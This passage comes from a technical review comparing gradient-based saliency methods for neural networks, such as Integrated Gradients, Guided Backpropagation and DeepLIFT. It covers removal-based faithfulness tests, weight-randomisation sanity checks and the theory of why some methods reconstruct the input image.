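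Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. This makes the gaps hard to detect, so the tester can run the original network without retraining. Rong and colleagues report that ROAD cuts computation by up to 99% and improves agreement between tests that remove the most important pixels first and tests that remove the least important first.

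Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, used ROAD to compare the raw gradient with Integrated Gradients on 1,000 images from each of three collections. Higher scores are better:

| Images | Raw gradient, ordinary training | Integrated Gradients, ordinary training | Raw gradient, adversarial training | Integrated Gradients, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
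| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.40 |

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small input changes designed to cause errors. Integrated Gradients led under both kinds of training, and under a third kind, which smooths the network's internal signals. Integrated Gradients used a baseline of zero, while ROAD fills gaps from neighbouring pixels, so the lead did not depend on an exact match between the baseline and the replacement value. Bhusal and colleagues did not include Gradient × Input, so we can't tell from their results whether averaging the gradients produced the lead.

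### Inputs with parts that cannot matter

Another way to avoid unnatural images is to control which parts of the input the network can use. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) arranged images of different classes in a grid. An intact network can draw evidence from any cell, so an attribution outside the correct cell is not necessarily an error. They disconnected parts of the network so that the output for each class depended only on its own cell. Any attribution to another cell was then certainly wrong, and the test needed no replacement value.

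This catches some methods that ordinary tests might favour. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues' masking method scores a pixel by the network's average output over the random masks that leave it visible. That average can be well above zero even for a pixel with no influence.

The test can't distinguish gradient methods from baseline-referenced ones, though. If a cell has no route to the output, every derivative for that cell is zero, both at the input and all along the path from the baseline. The raw gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients must therefore all give it zero, and so must DeepLIFT, because its multipliers follow the same routes. Testers can separate these methods only by how they rank the features that do matter, and the correct attributions for those features are usually unknown. Shrikumar and colleagues came closer to having them by using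 simulated DNA sequences.

### Ten measures on twelve tasks

Guo and colleagues also ran the broadest comparison. They were testing their own method, DeepFaith, which trains a separate network to produce attributions. They scored it and a range of existing methods on ten measures of faithfulness, ranked the methods on each measure, and averaged the ranks. For the image tasks there were 15 methods, and a lower average is better:

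| Images | Network | Raw gradient | Guided Backpropagation | Gradient × Input | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | DeiT | 13.2 | 12.3 | 5.7 | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| Retinal scans | EfficientNet | 11.0 | 6.5 | 12.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 |
| Retinal scans | ResNet50 | 12.8 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| ImageNet | DeiT | 10.7 | 11.4 | 5.3 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet | 11.1 | 10.3 | 12.9 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
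| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 10.6 | 10.4 | 10.7 | 5.4 | 8.4 |

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT ranked well ahead of the raw gradient on all six tasks, but apparently for different reasons on different networks. On DeiT, a transformer, Gradient × Input ranked slightly ahead of both, so multiplying by the displacement was enough, which fits the second view. On the convolutional networks, Gradient × Input ranked about as low as the raw gradient or lower, and only the methods that also average slopes did well, which fits the first view.

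These ranks call for some caution. Guo and colleagues used Captum's default settings, which take the absolute value of the gradient for saliency, so the raw gradient also lost its sign. The detailed scores they print for ImageNet with DeiT duplicate those for retinal scans with EfficientNet, so readers can't check the ranks for the ImageNet task.

The raw gradient did not trail in the same way on the six text and tabular tasks. DeepLIFT ranked below it on five, and Integrated Gradients clearly led it only for an LSTM that classified film reviews (3.3 against 5.2, among nine methods). On four tasks, Integrated Gradients and the raw gradient had the same scores to three decimal places on at least eight of the ten measures. Two different calculations should rarely agree so closely, so these ties are poor evidence that the methods are equally faithful. Guo and colleagues did not test Gradient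 × Input on text or tables.

Averaging the ranks over ten measures also counts nearly the same result twice, because region perturbation is almost 1 minus the deletion score. For retinal scans with DeiT, Integrated Gradients scored 0.547 on region perturbation and 0.449 on deletion, and the raw gradient scored 0.314 and 0.685, so each pair adds up to almost 1.

Other measures contradict each other outright. These are the scores for retinal scans with EfficientNet:

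| Method | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.259 | 0.347 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.362 | 0.847 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.365 | 0.853 |
| Raw gradient | 0.434 | 0.528 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.551 | 0.531 |

Integrated Gradients has the best deletion score of the five and the worst insertion score. Removing its top-ranked areas quickly breaks the prediction, but restoring those areas does not bring the prediction back. A study that reported only one of these scores would rank Integrated Gradients first or last, depending on which score it used.

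### High scores without a baseline

Guided Backpropagation's insertion score in that table is not an isolated case. Shu (2025), in *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Image Classification*, scored three of the methods on photographs of birds, pets and dogs. Averaged over the three collections and multiplied by 100, the scores for ordinarily trained networks were:

| Network | Score | Raw gradient | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
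|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Insertion | 19.1 | 25.9 | 25.0 |
| ResNet-18 | Deletion | 5.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Insertion | 33.9 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Deletion | 9.5 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | Insertion | 26.1 | 38.2 | 34.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | Deletion | 7.1 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| ViT-B/32 | Insertion | 40.9 | 40.9 | 47.0 |
| ViT-B/32 | Deletion | 9.9 | 9.9 | 7.3 |

Integrated Gradients beat the raw gradient on insertion in all 12 combinations of network and collection, and on deletion in ten of them. But on the three convolutional networks, Guided Backpropagation had better averages than Integrated Gradients on both scores. A method can therefore score well on these tests without averaging gradients or multiplying by a displacement, which the first two views treat as the sources of the advantage. (Whether Guided Backpropagation's maps depend on what the network has learned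 is a separate question, which randomisation tests address.)

On the transformer, ViT-B/32, Guided Backpropagation scored almost exactly the same as the raw gradient. The method changes the gradient only at ReLUs, and this kind of transformer uses a smoother function called GELU instead.

Shu mainly aimed to improve maps by changing how the network is trained, and in some cases the training mattered as much as the attribution method. On the bird photographs with DenseNet-121, the new training raised the raw gradient's insertion score from 16.83 to 26.57, close to the 26.51 that Integrated Gradients scored on the ordinarily trained network. When scores come from different networks, a higher score can therefore reflect a network that is easier to explain rather than a better attribution method.

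### Scores that follow the network's confidence

Removal scores also depend on the network's initial confidence. In *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026) trained two ResNet-18 networks to recognise heartbeats that show a risk of a dangerous rhythm disorder. One was trained on plain drawings of the heart's electrical signal, and the other on the same drawings with colour filling the area under the part that indicates risk. To measure faithfulness, the researchers altered the regions each method marked as important and recorded how far the predicted risk fell.

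For the colour network, faithfulness rose closely with the predicted probability of risk (rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 across methods). Guided Backpropagation had a median score of 0.698 on at-risk heartbeats that the network detected and −0.092 on those it missed. Much of this is because a prediction can't fall below zero. Altering the image can lower a predicted risk of 0.9 by as much as 0.9, but it can lower a predicted risk of 0.05 by at most 0.05, however good the map is.

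Differences in how many heartbeats each network recognises confound comparisons between networks. The colour network recognised 85 of 125 at-risk heartbeats at the first visit and the plain network only 23, and every attribution method scored higher on the colour network. When Hutchinson and colleagues looked only at the 20 heartbeats that both networks recognised, the colour network's advantage disappeared, and for Integrated Gradients and the raw gradient it reversed.

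Attribution methods tested on the same predictions share the same starting confidence, so it can't favour one of them in the same way. Confident predictions still dominate the scores, however, and the differences between methods were small here. The median scores for the colour network were:

| Method | First visit (125 heartbeats, 17 people) | Second visit (49 heartbeats, 7 people) |
|---|---|---|
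| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.616 |
| Raw gradient | 0.626 | 0.635 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.617 | 0.685 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.591 | 0.639 |

Integrated Gradients ranked first of the four at one visit and last at the other, but with so few people, neither ranking means much. Occlusion had much higher medians, 0.818 and 0.875. This would be expected under the second view, because occlusion measures the effect of altering a region in much the same way as the test does. Gradient × Input was not among the eight methods.

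### Orderings by test

Integrated Gradients usually beats the raw gradient on images when testers keep the original network, but not after retraining. Its position relative to Gradient × Input and Guided Backpropagation changes with the network and the measure:

| Test | Methods compared | Ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity-n (Ancona and colleagues) | Occlusion, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation; no raw gradient | Occlusion leads on small groups, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on large ones |
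| Sums over groups of pixels (Guo and colleagues) | Raw gradient, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and others | Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT beat the raw gradient and Gradient × Input on retinal scans, but some other methods beat both; all scores are close to zero on ImageNet |
| ROAR (Hooker and colleagues) | Raw gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients | A random ranking usually beats all three; the raw gradient beats Integrated Gradients |
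| ROAD (Bhusal and colleagues) | Raw gradient, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients leads throughout |
| Disconnected grid (Rao and colleagues) | Any method that follows the network's connections back from the output | All pass by construction |
| Average rank on ten measures, images (Guo and colleagues) | Raw gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and others | Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT beat the raw gradient; Gradient × Input matches them only on the transformer |
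| Average rank on ten measures, text and tables (Guo and colleagues) | Raw gradient, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and others; no Gradient × Input | Integrated Gradients and the raw gradient are mostly close; DeepLIFT is usually lower |
| Insertion and deletion (Shu) | Raw gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation has the best averages on convolutional networks, Integrated Gradients on the transformer |
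| Altered heartbeat images (Hutchinson and colleagues) | Raw gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and others; no Gradient × Input | These four are close, and their order changes between visits |

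## Do the maps depend on the trained model? Guided Backpropagation and randomisation tests

Guided Backpropagation had the best average insertion and deletion scores on Shu's convolutional networks. But on networks of that kind, its maps hardly change when researchers overwrite the layers that distinguish between classes. Raw gradients usually have lower removal scores, but their maps change as soon as the network does. Both are gradient-based saliency methods, but they fail in different ways, so their scores need separate explanations.

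### Randomising weights and labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps depend on what a network has learned. They computed a map for a trained network, replaced some of its weights with random numbers, and recomputed the map for the same image. They began with the layer closest to the output and worked down until the whole network was random. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest as trained.

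They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks to memorise more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The networks were Inception v3, which classifies ImageNet photographs, and two smaller ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, one convolutional and one fully connected. Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of two maps in four ways:

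- the rank correlation of the signed attributions
- the rank correlation of their absolute values
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch
- the correlation between histograms of the edge directions in each map (HOG)

They used SSIM and HOG only for the photographs. When they compared real maps with random noise, all four measures were close to zero.

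| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | The map changes | The map changes substantially |
| Guided Backpropagation | The map hardly changes | The map changes, but most of the digit still gets positive attributions |
| Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients | The signs change, but the object's outline stays visible | The signs change, but the digit's outline stays visible |

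In one example, a network estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Guided Backpropagation's map for the trained network was almost indistinguishable from its map for a network with entirely random weights.

That result may overstate the problem. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that kept Guided Backpropagation's maps identical when randomisation reached the early layers. But the maps also stayed the same when Sixt and colleagues randomised the last layer of VGG-16 in their own tests, so the finding holds for the later layers.

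### Why the outline survives

Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients multiply a slope by the displacement. Randomising the network changes the slope but not the displacement. Suppose an image has ten pixels, eight black (0) and two white (1), and the baseline is black:

| Pixel | Displacement | Slope, trained network | Slope, random network | Attribution, trained | Attribution, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
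| A (white) | 1 | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| B (white) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Eight black pixels | 0 | Any | Any | 0 | 0 |

By absolute value, A ranks above B in the trained network and below it in the random one. The rank correlation of the absolute values is still 0.98, because the eight black pixels tie at zero in both networks. With the signs included, the correlation is −0.11. A picture that shows only magnitudes has two bright pixels on a black background for both networks, just like the original image. The raw gradient isn't multiplied by the displacement, so it need not preserve this outline.

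An earlier workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that the result for Integrated Gradients came from the black background, which covers nearly 80% of a typical handwritten digit. They repeated the test on 50 digits and found that the signed correlation fell to zero as they randomised the network. The correlation of absolute values, measured only on pixels that weren't black, levelled off at about 0.4. Multiplying the digits by random vectors instead of gradients gave almost the same figure, 0.42, so the remaining similarity came from the brightness of the pixels.

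Sundararajan and Taly also noted that software usually rescales each map to fill the available range of brightness. This rescaling hides how the sum of the attributions shrank towards zero as the network became random.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, confirmed the explanation by computing Integrated Gradients with and without the displacement. On an Inception network, the maps without it looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, while the full maps still showed the object. Removing the displacement roughly halved the SSIM. Kokhlikyan and colleagues expect DeepLIFT to keep the outline for the same reason.

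The effect did not appear with text. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomised BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews, both versions gave maps with a median similarity close to zero. A word's attribution is the sum of the attributions to the numbers in its embedding, so positive and negative terms can cancel. An embedding also has no outline for a reader to recognise.

The raw gradient therefore does better than Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients on this test, at least by the measures that respond to magnitude or structure. On signed rank correlation, the three methods gave the same curve for Inception v3. The displacement helps a method on deletion tests but hurts it here.

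Keeping the outline may not be a fault. In a linear network with random weights, Integrated Gradients gives each pixel wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′), which Adebayo and colleagues describe as a noisy version of the input. (Their formula gives half this value, apparently by mistake.) But this product is exactly what the pixel contributed to the output relative to the baseline. The outline is misleading only if a reader takes it as evidence that the network has learned to find the object.

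### A negative signal in two ReLU layers

Guided Backpropagation doesn't multiply by the displacement, so its failure needs another explanation, which starts with the negative signals it discards at each ReLU. Take a network with two pixels, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and two layers of ReLUs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂)

k₁ = ReLU(2h₁ − h₂), k₂ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂)

All four ReLUs are active. Let the output for one class be k₁ − 3k₂. Ordinary backpropagation sends a signal of 1 to k₁ and −3 to k₂. The signal at h₁ is then 2 × 1 + 1 × (−3) = −1, and at h₂ it is −1 × 1 + 1 × (−3) = −4, so both pixels count against the class.

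Guided Backpropagation discards the −3 at k₂, leaving only the signal from k₁, which gives 2 at h₁ and −1 at h₂. It then discards the −1, so the map is (2, 0) and x₁ appears to support the class.

Now replace the output weights, as a randomisation test would, so that the output is 2k₁ + k₂:

| Output | Raw gradient | Guided Backpropagation | Guided Backpropagation, largest value rescaled to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
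| k₁ − 3k₂ | (−1, −4) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2k₁ + k₂ | (5, −1) | (5, 0) | (1, 0) |

The raw gradient for x₁ changes sign, but the rescaled Guided Backpropagation map stays the same. In a network this small, other weights could still change the map. For example, it would be (1, 1) if only k₂ had a positive weight. In a wide network, many positive signals reach each layer, and their average depends much less on the individual weights.

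### How the positive signals rebuild the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) derived that average in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They considered a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected output layer, all with random Gaussian weights. Each filter w is applied to small patches of the image. On a patch p, the filter is active only if w·p is positive, so every active filter is at an angle of less than 90 degrees to the patch.

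The map at that patch is a sum of the active filters, each multiplied by the signal that comes back to it from the output. In the raw gradient, positive and negative signals are equally common, so the filters tend to cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation keeps only the positive signals, so the filters reinforce one another in the direction of the patch, while their components in other directions cancel. If c is the standard deviation of the filter weights and inactive filters count as zero, the average filter is

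(c / √(2π)) × p / ‖p‖

This is the patch itself, apart from its overall strength. Together, the patches form an approximate copy of the image, whichever class the user asks about.

The tendency is already visible with eight filters of length 1 that point in directions 45° apart. With the patch at 0°, the filters at −45°, 0° and 45° are active. If their signals are 1, 1 and −1, the raw gradient is (1, −1.41), which is 55° away from the patch. Guided Backpropagation drops the third filter and gives (1.71, −0.71), which is only 23° away. Guided Backpropagation's angle from the patch shrinks towards zero as the number of random filters grows.

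The copy is good because convolutional filters are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters, each covering 3 × 3 colour pixels, are enough to bring the error below 0.1. A fully connected layer has to match the entire image at once. In their experiments, one with 70,000 neurons gave a worse copy than a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

Training makes the copy selective. The first layer of a trained network responds mainly to edges, and the later convolutional layers filter out more of the background, leaving what looks like a clean drawing of the object. Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into VGG-16 up to a chosen layer and left the later layers random. Once the convolutional layers up to the start of the last block had trained weights, loading the rest made almost no difference to the map. Guided Backpropagation therefore depends on the weights of the early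 layers, but hardly at all on those of the final ones.

They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The raw gradient changed considerably, but the Guided Backpropagation map looked almost the same.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extended the theory by showing that the filters in a wide layer don't have to be Gaussian as long as they point in every direction equally often. Their theory also predicts that removing weights affects the maps more than randomising weights does, because removal leaves too few directions to rebuild the input. When they set most of the weights in VGG-16's top layers to zero, the maps did lose much of their content.

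This account may also explain why Guided Backpropagation can do well on removal tests. As Zheng and colleagues point out, it highlights pixels that activate many neurons. Removing those pixels therefore disrupts the prediction, even if the map does not depend on the predicted class.

Adding a baseline would not fix Guided Backpropagation. Multiplying its maps by the displacement from the baseline did not stop its false positives on DNA, and averaging the maps along a path could not restore negative signals that each map had already lost. Raw gradients keep those signals, so their low scores on removal tests must have another cause, such as saturation, noise or the missing displacement.

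### When positive weights erase the class

Sixt and colleagues found a related problem in several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) that pass back only positive contributions. In these versions, each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. They proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, which turns every signal into a multiple of the same vector. After rescaling, the map therefore looks the same for every class.

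Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 70% of its score to the neuron directly below it and 30% to the other. The scores start as (1, 0) for one class and (0, 1) for another. After one layer, they are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). After five, they are (0.505, 0.495) and (0.495, 0.505), which makes them nearly the same for both classes.

The theorem doesn't cover Guided Backpropagation, because discarding signals is not a matrix multiplication. Sixt and colleagues refer to Nie and colleagues for an explanation of the method, but they also measured a similar convergence themselves. They replaced the signal at a late layer with two random signals and compared the results at earlier layers. For Guided Backpropagation and most of the other modified rules, the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, reached at least 0.99.

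DeepLIFT, like Guided Backpropagation, replaces the ordinary gradient rule at each ReLU, but it was the only modified rule in Sixt and colleagues' study that passed the randomisation test. It keeps separate totals for positive and negative contributions, and a negative weight moves credit from one total to the other. When Sixt and colleagues blocked this exchange, DeepLIFT converged like the other modified rules. Raw gradients and Integrated Gradients also avoid this convergence, because they use the network's positive and negative weights unchanged.

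### Tasks that both gradient methods pass

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images distorted the original results. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, and most ImageNet photographs have one centred object. A random convolutional network may respond to that object because nothing else is there. The random network's map can then resemble the trained network's even if the attribution method works.

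They designed tasks where the two maps ought to differ:

- **Half digits:** a network learned to tell whole digits from digits without their bottom half.
- **Digits with shapes:** the images combined a digit with a rectangle, a circle or nothing. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition.
- **Pairs of photographs:** each image put two photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, but the label depended only on the one from a chosen group of classes.

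Guided Backpropagation produced different maps for trained and random networks on all three tasks. On the digits with shapes and the pairs, both Guided Backpropagation and the raw gradient highlighted the relevant object for trained networks, while the maps for random networks included the irrelevant one. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer raw gradients and may be too weak to distinguish between methods at all.

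Their evidence refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the trained model. It doesn't show that the method responds to the final layers, because networks trained for different tasks can differ in every layer. The early layers can learn to filter out an object that never affects the label. That fits Nie and colleagues' theory that the trained convolutional layers determine which parts of the image the copy contains. A stricter check would compare one network's maps for two objects in the same picture. Nie and colleagues made a similar comparison with 10,000 ImageNet photographs, and found that Guided Backpropagation's maps for two randomly chosen classes differed much less than the raw gradient's.

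### Noise and what randomisation leaves in place

Adebayo and colleagues presented a change in the map as a minimum requirement, but other researchers began to treat a larger change as better. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show why this is a mistake in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. If two maps are independent noise, their expected covariance is zero, which puts SSIM close to its best possible score for this test. Noisy methods therefore score well whether or not they are faithful. Raw gradients in deep ReLU networks are known to be noisy, which may account for part of their lead on this test.

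Randomising from the top also leaves much of the network intact. If a lower layer doesn't respond to a patch of plain grass, the random layers above it can't use that patch, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. Strongly active neurons are likely to stay influential too. Suppose two groups have the same number of neurons, but those in one group are ten times as active. If the stronger group's total contribution through random weights is positive, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of matching it.

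Zheng and colleagues doubt that strong activations explain Guided Backpropagation's behaviour. When they sent signals back from only the weakest 10% of active neurons in a layer, the maps for the higher layers were the same as those from the strongest 10%.

Skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34, the class scores still correlated with the original ones. The network's output had changed only a little, so a completely different map would misrepresent it.

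Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with a removal test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, in which they replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions with blurred patches. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the raw gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients on the removal test, but did worse than all three on the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only to check whether a map changes at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

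Even that check depends on the measure of similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested the maps that a vision transformer produces as part of its own design. After full randomisation, the top tenth of patches overlapped with the original top tenth by only 0.109, about what chance would give. The cosine similarity between the maps was still 0.963, close to the maximum of 1, because the maps were smooth and had no negative values.

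*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found the opposite disagreement for a variant of LRP on VGG16. After the last three layers were randomised, rank correlation was about 1.00 and HOG about 0.99, but SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56. A tester who used only SSIM could have passed a method whose ranking of the pixels had not changed. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues, and uses HOG and the rank correlation of absolute values. This rank correlation can still penalise Integrated Gradients on images with large areas of the baseline colour.

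The order of randomisation also matters. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, notes that some testers randomise layers from the input upwards. Binder and colleagues consider this promising because it destroys the strong activations that survive when testers start from the output.

### What a pass can rule out

Some uses require a map that passes the randomisation test. If a user wants to know why a network chose "cat" over "dog", the answer depends on the last layer, so a map that stays the same when that layer is randomised can't explain the choice. An engineer looking for a fault in the later layers also needs a map that changes when those layers are randomised. However, Sixt and colleagues suggest that a map of low-level features may be good enough for finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where the disease affects the whole brain and there is little conflicting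 evidence.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence about faithfulness than failing it. A program could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and print the output as a map. Any change to the weights would produce a completely different map, so the program would pass, although its maps would contain no information about which pixels mattered. *GeoXplain* (2026), which explains the forecasts of the weather model Aurora, reports that its maps collapsed once randomisation had reached the whole network. The paper calls this necessary for trustworthy attribution but not proof of scientific validity.

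The raw gradient passes the randomisation test, but this result is limited in the same way. In the one-ReLU network, the gradient assigns zero to a feature that produced the entire output. Randomising the weights would not reveal this error, because the test checks only whether the attribution changes, not whether it was originally correct.
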